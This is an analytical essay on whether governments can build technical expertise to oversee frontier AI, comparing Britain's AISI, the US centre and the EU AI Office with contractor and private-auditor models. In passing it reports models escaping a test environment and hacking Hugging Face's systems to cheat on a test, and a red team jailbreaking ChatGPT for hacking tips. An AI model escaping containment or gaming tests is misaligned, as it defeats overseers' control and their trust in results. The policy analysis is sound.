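# Can governments keep enough in-house technical expertise to oversee frontier AI?

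## What overseeing frontier AI requires and who does it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models can write software, answer questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. Governments want to know whether a new model would help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, and whether its maker can keep it under control. Several governments have set up public bodies to assess these risks.

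Their main instrument is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might set a model a few hundred hacking exercises and count how many it finishes, or spend a week trying to talk it into answering a question it should refuse. Few people can design such a test, run it and work out what the result means, and most of them could earn far more at the companies whose models they would be testing.

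In-house expertise is the technical knowledge of a government body's own employees. A government can also hire a contractor, an outside organisation that does technical work for it and reports to it. A private auditor is also an outside organisation, but it checks a company against a standard, and that company usually pays the fee. The same firm could work as a contractor and an auditor in the same month.

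### Five tasks and the knowledge each one takes

Oversight involves writing rules, reading what companies submit, running evaluations, investigating incidents and deciding on enforcement. A generalist official, meaning someone with a background in law, economics or administration and none in machine learning, could do much of this work.

Writing rules is the most familiar part of oversight. A lawyer can draft a duty to test a model before release, or to report a serious incident within so many days, without knowing how the model works. But technical knowledge is needed to decide which models the rule covers, which tests count, and what result is bad enough to stop a release. Drafters can put off those decisions. Much of the detail under the European Union's AI Act is in a Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose signatories are presumed to comply with the Act. Martino Lena (2026), in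 *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Code specifies the stages of development at which a company must disclose information, and largely leaves the company to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Such rules are quicker to write and probably age better, but they leave the technical work to whoever has to read the disclosures.

That reader mainly gets the system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Anyone patient can follow much of it, but choices that look like technical details can mislead. Martino Lena takes an example from section 10.1.1 of OpenAI's card for its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so the model may decline when a tester asks for something dangerous to measure whether it can do it. A refusal doesn't show whether the model was able to do the task. OpenAI counted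 refusals as successes, which errs towards overstating what the model can do. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30. OpenAI's method would give it 70%, while a company that counted refusals as failures would report 40% for the same behaviour. An official comparing those two scores would think one model far more dangerous than the other, and could not discover the mistake from the scores alone.

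The same card contains a bigger decision. OpenAI released Astra even though it reports that the model's reasoning, the working it produces before it answers, has become harder to monitor and that the monitoring is less reliable. The company treated the model's underlying alignment (roughly, its disposition to behave as its makers intend) as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that more experts would not settle whether that was acceptable, because they would still be grading against the company's own standards, and because better science cannot by itself decide what counts as harmful. That seems right, and it favours generalists, since a minister has a better claim than an engineer to decide how much risk the public should bear. But the minister first has to learn that the company made such a decision, and spotting it usually takes a reader who has run similar tests and knows the alternatives.

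Generalists are least useful for running evaluations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and extract hacking tips. It shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the weakness and report back, and each fix requires another round of attacks. This work requires people who can devise the attacks and build software to run them in bulk, as well as people who know enough about computer security or virology to tell a useful answer from one that only sounds expert. Failed attacks are the hardest results to interpret, because they may mean either that the safeguards are good or that the attackers were not good enough.

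Investigating an AI incident takes a mixture of general and technical skills. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. An investigator would want to establish what instructions the models had, which barrier failed first, and whether OpenAI's explanation fits the logs. Some of this work is the same as in accident investigations in any industry, such as taking statements, building a timeline and checking who knew what and when. Reading the logs requires security engineers. Explaining why a model acted as it did requires people who study model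 behaviour, and even they cannot always do it.

A letter of 4 September 2026 from a committee of the UK Parliament illustrates how oversight divides into technical and non-technical work. In questions about the incident, it asked the government what reporting requirements exist, whether they are adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from the companies are still enough. Asking these questions takes no technical background, and neither does answering the first. The letter also asked how confident the government was that developers test robustly enough before release, which only someone who has examined the tests closely can answer honestly. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, a former adviser to AISI, argues more generally that governments need the ability to interpret how a system behaves as well as regulation, and that the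 gap between what AI can do and what officials can oversee is still widening.

Enforcement is the part of AI oversight that most resembles other regulators' work. Competition and financial authorities hear a company's side, weigh the evidence, set a penalty and defend it in court, mostly with lawyers and economists. An AI case, however, may depend on a disputed technical finding. The EU can require a company to reduce a systemic risk (the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) only after an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. The company's researchers may well argue that the evaluation was flawed. An official with no technical adviser would then have to decide whether to believe the evaluators or the people who built the model.

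A body of generalists could therefore write most of a law and run most of an enforcement case, but it would have to rely on what others told it for nearly everything in between. Britain has an old example of where that leads. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, its AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. Britain responded in 1833 by creating an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

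### The public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to bring AI researchers into the state. AISI has no statute of its own. It is a directorate, or section, of a government department, which until 2026 was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The prime minister broke up DSIT on 22 July 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

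AISI's role is to build an evidence base on AI risks to inform government decisions, as Narayan described it in a ministerial answer of 28 April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It does not regulate anyone, and it relies on company-granted access, which it has only because developers agree to give it. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think highly of that record but warn that the arrangement is under threat, because AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

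In 2026, according to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give AISI access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but each time it decided how much outsiders would see, and it could grant or refuse access next time.

AISI's budget is easier to establish than its headcount. DSIT (2025) put the budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then to 2029/30 to maintain current operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without specifying the period. If the new money covered the three financial years from 2027/28, AISI would have about £100 million a year. DSIT counted over 100 technical staff in July 2026,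 and Narayan gave the same figure in October, but The Star had reported roughly 100 employees of all kinds in May. These figures are hard to reconcile because the AI Security Institute also lists policy, operations and strategy teams. The Star's figure is probably imprecise, and the true total is probably above 100.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Companies work with it voluntarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, traces this arrangement to the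 Biden administration, when the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new body and follow its testing guidelines. In September 2026 Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a further voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the same report. It lacks a permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could politicise the centre's findings. CAISI has nothing like the role of the federal agency that the report cites as a comparison, which runs its own crash tests on cars, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards.

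The European Union started from legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, has been able to use three of them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as a sequence that escalates:

- **Article 91, documents.** The Office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on models and other evidence of compliance. A company that fails to respond, or sends incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine.
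- **Article 92, evaluations.** The Office can test a model itself, after consulting the Board that the Act sets up. The text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two grounds: the documents were insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, access can run through an API (the interface through which outside software sends a model queries) or extend to source code.
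- **Article 93, corrections.** The Commission can request that a company comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* shows that the Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company.

Stan reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Office can test a model for compliance only after concluding that the documents do not answer the question, so it needs people who can read a system card well enough to identify what is missing. It has more choice over who then does the testing, because Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

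Sources differ on how many people the Office has for this. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes a reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff, with "over 40" in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds, especially cybersecurity. That could mean as few as 21 technical specialists. Stan, writing on 28 July 2026, gives the evaluation unit 36 people. Different dates or ways of counting could explain the gap, which hardly affects the overall picture.

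| Body | Legal basis | Annual budget | Total staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No power to compel; tests by agreement with developers | £66m for 2025/26, then £60m a year planned to 2029/30: DSIT, October 2025. Further £120m, period not stated: HM Treasury, October 2026 | Roughly 100, probably too low: The Star, May 2026 | Over 100: DSIT, July 2026, and Narayan, October 2026 |
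| CAISI | Voluntary arrangements with developers | $10m: ABC News, November 2026 | No public count | No public count |
| AI Office | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No public figure | Over 140: Virkkunen in Pisonero Hernández, before August 2026 | Most of a safety unit of over 40: Virkkunen in Pisonero Hernández, before August 2026. Unit of 36: Stan, July 2026 |

AISI has the largest known technical staff of the three, but it cannot compel companies to give it access. The AI Office can, though it may have only a fifth as many specialists. Hiring more staff would not give AISI that power, and the usefulness of the AI Office's access depends on what its specialists are able to find.

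### Where the expertise should sit

There are three competing views on who should do the technical work of oversight. The first is that governments should employ the experts themselves, because a state that cannot test a model or evaluate a safety claim has to believe what it is told. The second is that governments should buy the technical work from private auditors and contractors, and keep a small team with enough expertise to specify the work and judge the result. The third is that companies should do the testing, because they have the models, the computers and most of the specialists, and that government should hold them accountable for what they report.

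Existing arrangements and proposals already mix these. The Commission can appoint outside experts, Anthropic has promised to admit third-party evaluators, and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

The disagreement is largely about facts, including how many experts a government needs. Someone who thinks thirty good people can keep watch on a handful of companies will worry less about salaries than someone who thinks it takes several hundred. Advocates of in-house expertise also have to believe that governments can recruit despite what companies pay, that recruits stay long enough to be useful before industry hires them back, and that a technical body can keep its staff and independence when it loses political support. Their case also depends on what government testers, auditors and the companies' own staff each find and miss. If the companies'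 tests already caught nearly everything that AISI's red team catches, the case for a large public staff would be weak even if hiring one were easy.

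## The case for building expertise inside government

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that oversight depends on technical judgement. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out plans for the institute, argued that governments could not respond well to AI until they understood it better. It also pointed out that companies ran most evaluations of the leading models themselves, and outsiders could not verify the results.

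The main argument against buying technical judgement from outside instead is that buying it well also takes expertise. An informed buyer is a body that knows enough to specify outside technical work and judge the result. Kelman, in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, takes up Donald Kettl's 1993 argument that government must be a "smart buyer". Kelman says the buyer has to work out what to ask for and on what terms, pick a good supplier, and manage the contract afterwards. He regards these as different skills from the supplier's, and says the buyer need not know how to make the product.

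At face value, this suggests that a good contracts office would be enough, which counts against the in-house view. That may well be true for computers, one of Kelman's examples, because a buyer can check a computer against a published specification, but most AI evaluations have no such specification. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a model could help a novice break into a hospital's network. One firm spends two days on it and reports that the model refused. Another spends three weeks, finds a way past the refusals, gives the model hacking tools, and reports that it succeeded in a third of its attempts. Both reports could be honest, but a ministry that had hired only the first firm would be wrongly reassured.

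To get careful testing from a contractor, a government would have to specify how hard the testers should try, which tools the model gets and how to count a refusal. Anyone able to write that contract could probably run the test. If buyers can't tell careful work from quick work, careful firms will tend to lose bids to cheaper ones, so the market won't fix the problem. This seems the best argument for having at least some experts on staff.

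Some tests also require secret information. A tester judging whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would really help someone has to know which steps are hard, and states do not publish that. DSIT concluded that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* likewise reserves comprehensive national security testing of AI for the federal government. DSIT's "only" is a bit strong, since governments routinely give contractors security clearance, but an official still has to decide what the contractor may see and check the answer against what the intelligence agencies know.

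To test AI models in secret, a government needs classified computing power and security-cleared staff as well as technical expertise. In 2025, according to the America First Policy Institute, the US military's Central Command acquired 28 high-end AI chips for classified work, and its chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks. Commercial data centres were using tens of thousands. AISI's technical jobs are open to almost all nationalities, according to its *Careers* page, but the standard security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level ten or more. Not every role needs clearance, but a researcher who has just arrived from San Francisco may be unable to work on secret tests, which are the ones that most need a government to run them.

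Financial independence is another reason to employ testers in government. An auditor that displeases a company may lose it as a client, and a company's own safety staff work for the people who want to release the model. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, said in The Star's profile that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI.

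The state pays AISI's staff, but AISI still depends on the companies for access to their models. Writing as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) says developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous. That is probably partly true, though a director could be expected to think so. In September 2026, access stopped for a reason unrelated to rigour. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite press reports that the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days.

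### How Britain built AISI

The argument also depends on qualified people taking the jobs. Its advocates say they will if the institution is exempt from the usual rules, and they cite AISI as their main evidence.

In April 2023 the UK government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published that June, said that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and would have the same freedom to make decisions quickly that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic.

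When Hogarth started, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join and had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of experience in the field between them. Some had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety non-profits. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, agreed to become research director while keeping his university post. Hogarth also brought in Ollie Ilott, a civil servant from the prime minister's private office who knew how to get things done in Whitehall, to run the organisation.

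In *Frontier AI Taskforce*, his second progress report, Hogarth put the team's combined experience at 150 years. This is a generous measure, because ten people with five years each count the same as two people with 25. But the taskforce went from one researcher to a working team in a few months, which is fast for any employer. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes the same report as saying that the hardest part was persuading leading researchers to join the government at all.

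The taskforce became AISI in November 2023. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, issued before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, counted more than 30 technical researchers. By August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, AISI employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. The Star later gave a figure of roughly 100 employees, which appears to count only the technical staff. AISI's recruits included Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. Its careers page now lists Irving and Gal as former office-holders. The August 2025 figures give nearly two other employees for every technical specialist, a ratio that matters to anyone planning to copy AISI. Some of the non-technical staff do policy work, and others handle administration that would otherwise take up researchers' time.

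AISI also needed a way round ordinary recruitment. Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates those appointments, can grant exceptions. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), people in AI expect to start work about a week after applying. When AISI asked for help in 2024, the Commission responded with "Class Approvals", which let AISI make a small number of appointments within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still faced several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results and raised the allowance as AISI's reporting improved. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

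The first researchers arrived the year before that scheme began. A chair with the prime minister's support and £100 million evidently helped a good deal in the early months, and the formal exception probably mattered more for growth. The taskforce's spending still came under the usual Treasury controls, ministers answered to Parliament for it, and appointees had to follow the normal rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving, as the Frontier AI Taskforce itself stressed. Hogarth later described AISI to Transformer as resembling "great startups within government".

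### Who wants in-house experts, and for what

People who agree on little else support this view. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, wants Congress to write CAISI into law and give it $50 million to $100 million a year. It puts CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million. The institute would also let the head of an agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal recruitment and pay rules, modelled on a power the Pentagon already has. It argues that a small office watching the trends could have foreseen the shortage of electricity for data centres years ahead. It also wants CAISI to help American companies compete and to resist foreign regulation, including the EU's AI Act, and its case has little to do with restraining AI companies.

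The Centre for Future Generations wants experts who can make the EU AI Act work. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel call talent the "number one bottleneck" and urge the Commission to look beyond its own officials for a lead scientific adviser. They argue that the adviser will influence who else gets hired, and that strong researchers are reluctant to join an office without a strong scientist in charge. If Commission rules prevent outside recruitment, they suggest, the AI Office might have to confine itself to regulation and leave the scientific work to a new institution. Applications for the adviser post closed in December 2024, and Transformer found it still unfilled in autumn 2025.

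*Certified Safe* (2024) asks for much more than either. It proposes requiring companies to get a regulator's permission before they train a very large model, and again before they release it. The proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States and has more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts in its certification service. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine an agency reliably checking a company's experiments without substantial expertise. That is plausible for a regulator that decides whether a product can be sold. AISI makes no such decisions, and its founding paper ruled out designating any system as safe, so the FAA comparison doesn't show that a body like AISI needs nearly as many people.

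### A small core that directs outside work

*Certified Safe* also makes a milder version of the argument, in which only senior supervisors, especially those who decide on approvals, would need rare expertise, because the regulator could take automated evaluations from the more trusted developers and bring in academics as consultants. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so few cases would be open at once. The regulator would also gain knowledge that no single company has, because it would see confidential results from all the models it had certified.

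AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, worked partly in this way from the beginning. Within its first eleven weeks it engaged ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trail of Bits, a computer security firm. By the second report, Hogarth counted 11 partner organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to go further and have AISI help set requirements for private firms that test AI in sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify the firms that met them. Giving AISI this role would need a political decision to widen its remit.

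A core of this kind has to decide which dangers to test for, so it can't consist of contract managers. *Certified Safe* suggests that drawing up a complete list of requirements may be the hardest problem in the scheme. The paper makes a comparison with aviation, where one rule requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit in case the pilots become incapacitated. Aviation regulators have had decades of flights and crashes to learn from. Frontier AI is a few years old, and its regulators may write rules to prevent a repeat of the last accident but miss a new kind.

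The core must also be able to repeat some of a contractor's tests. AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect, should help, because several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. If a contractor builds a test in Inspect, a government researcher can rerun it, change the instructions and see whether the result holds. The core must also run or closely supervise classified tests, and it cannot leave the final judgement about what to tell ministers to a firm that might want the next contract. People who only read other people's results will probably lose the ability to produce their own, so the core should keep doing some testing itself, even where a contractor would be cheaper.

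The small-core version is easier to defend than the full one because it needs fewer recruits and directly addresses the informed-buyer argument. But each recruit has to do more, and losing its two best people would seriously weaken a team of ten.

### Whether government is too slow

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, doubts that a central government body could keep up with the technology. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) favours private bodies that government authorises and oversees. He thinks fixed pay scales and long hiring processes can keep experts out of public service, but he concedes in a footnote that the British and American institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable staff. He therefore does not count hiring among the problems peculiar to government.

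He argues more forcefully that overseeing AI will require using AI, much as nobody could govern the internet without going online, and that government agencies are usually late to adopt new tools. The America First Policy Institute, which is on the other side of the question, agrees that federal agencies are slow to do so. AISI is a fair counterexample. Its red team wrote software that automatically sends thousands of prompts to a chatbot that has refused a request, and outside evaluators chose to adopt Inspect. An ordinary department might not be able to do the same, since AISI's founders designed it to avoid working like one.

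The British example does less to answer two of Ball's other objections. One is that legislatures underfund technical agencies even when both parties support the work. He cites the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has struggled with too little money and outdated computers. CAISI's budget fits that pattern. The other is that companies will not give sensitive information to a body that might use it against them. AISI did obtain such access, and in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star. Its record shows that companies will share sensitive information with government experts who have no power to punish them, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a regulator.

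AISI shows that a government can recruit a large technical team quickly, but it had a prime minister's personal backing, generous funding, a special hiring route, freedom to recruit foreigners, a base in a city where AI researchers already wanted to live, and no regulatory duties. Nobody can tell from one case which of these it needed. The EU AI Office lacked most of them. It must hire EU citizens, faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities and takes months to fill a post, and its initial budget was less than half of AISI's, according to Transformer. It still attracted a researcher from Oxford and another recruit from Google. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, within months of its launch. Other governments can therefore attract good people too, but of these three, only Britain has clearly done so on this scale.

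Better evidence could come from within Britain. The Civil Service Commission has since extended Class Approvals to other organisations. If bodies without a prime minister's backing can also fill their technical posts, that would suggest the hiring rules explain more of the success in recruiting.

Even then, a method that works for one government might work less well if twenty use it. Ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, and they recruit from overlapping groups of people. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the EU AI Office, and at least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. Moves like these shift experts between public bodies without increasing the number who work for governments.

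## The case for private auditors and contractors

Experts who would never join a government may still be willing to do the same work for a contractor or a private auditor. Contractors and auditors have different incentives.

A contractor reports to the government, so its main temptation is to tell officials what they want to hear. A private auditor usually depends on the company it checks, which can hire a different auditor next year. Leading American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors of this kind. Some organisations have worked with both governments and AI companies. METR, then called ARC Evals, worked for Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and Anthropic later asked it to review a report on whether two Claude models might sabotage the company's work.

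Contractors can add skilled people quickly, but they don't give a government any new powers. If a developer refuses AISI access to a model, AISI's contractors can't test it either. The government also needs enough expertise to judge the contractors' work. Most recent proposals focus on auditors and are meant to solve both problems by requiring developers to arrange their own audits under rules the government sets.

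### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the fullest version of this case. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

The case for private auditors starts with the complaint that legislatures write broad duties and leave the detail to standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of industry engineers. Under one international standard for managing AI, a business sets its own objectives, such as fairness, and then documents how it pursues them. An honest auditor could certify a company against that standard without learning much about whether its products are safe. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly worry in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the EU AI Act's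 limits on AI systems that act on their own.

A regulatory market would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. It might be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or a principle that experts interpret.
2. Firms and non-profits apply for licences to act as private regulators. Each has to show that its methods would achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every company in the field to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Companies choose on cost and efficiency, and they can switch.
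4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, tests its clients and penalises them if they fall short.
5. The government keeps checking the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that performs badly.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would then license companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks could not get the model to help make such a weapon. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and raise that standard as methods improved.

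Supporters argue that private bodies could match what AI companies pay because they have no civil service pay scale. They could also raise money from investors and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Hadfield and Clark argue that even a government with excellent engineers would innovate less than private bodies, because public employees gain little from inventing a better test. Competition would reward whoever found a cheaper way to reach the required outcome.

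A private regulator could also work for several governments at once. Suppose one firm tests a model by auditing its training data and another by sampling its answers. Canada could license both firms while Japan licensed only the one it trusted, and a developer could choose the firm that both countries accepted. The two governments would not have to agree on a common standard, and a small country could rely on checks that a larger one had already made. Sharing regulators in this way seems to have an advantage over twenty national institutes competing for the same researchers.

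The private workforce is still small, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that non-profits and government-backed institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI. It puts METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, at 15 to 20. A legal duty to buy audits would bring in money and probably people, but AISI currently has the largest known team of outside testers.

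Frontier AI may also have too few companies to support a market of competing private regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that this competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. They expect governments to save effort by supervising perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With only a handful of frontier developers, a government could have to supervise as many regulators as there are companies. The model looks better suited to the thousands of banks and employers that use AI.

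### Ball's opt-in version

Ball borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark, but he would make the system voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies. Each would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. The commission would include officials such as the director of NIST and people appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would have no general power to write rules.

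In return for joining, a developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking damages for harm) when a user's misuse of its model caused the harm. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud 10,000 people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI would probably still have been open to such claims when its models broke into Hugging Face.

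Ball thinks companies would value this protection because the present law is uncertain. Judges and juries with no background in AI would decide after the fact how careful a developer should have been, and claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. Certification might also help a company sell to banks and hospitals. How many companies would join depends on how much they fear the courts. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection, for instance to incidents causing less than $500 million of property damage, but he expects that this could deter some companies.

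Ball also considers the risk that developers flock to the most lenient regulator. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every company that body had certified would lose protection, so each client has a reason to avoid a lax one. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and with so few developers it might be too blunt to use. Revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure, so a commission might well tolerate a good deal of mild leniency before revoking one.

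### A plan for auditing whole companies

Brundage and colleagues focus more on what an audit should contain than on creating a market. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from more auditing. Ball is also a co-author, though the paper notes that not all its authors endorse every claim.

The paper proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including the models it uses internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would read internal risk assessments and interview staff as well as test models. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier developers generally and the next one up as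 a near-term goal for the leading ones, while the top two are not yet feasible.

The paper proposes strict independence rules. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before working on certain jobs. Auditors would also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work.

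They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise accounting firms. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They suggest that insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay for audits, but say there is too little evidence to choose between them. They wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much further.

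### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who would measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these safeguards, by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the readings were unreliable.

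Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the economists' research network, compares the two arrangements:

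| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated fee, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Nobody verified the readings | Engineering colleges measured 20% of them again, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus payments in the second year |

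A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors under the old system can't have taken all the measurements they reported. To check their reports, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of old-system plants. Auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the limit, but the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

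Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants under the new rules, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

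The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at its plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. Part of that gap comes from a few extreme readings at old-system plants, which Duflo and colleagues think were genuine. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the gap. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Those penalties included cutting off utilities, which happened to nearly 10% of the plants in the year before the trial.

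The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee.

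### Choosing and paying AI auditors

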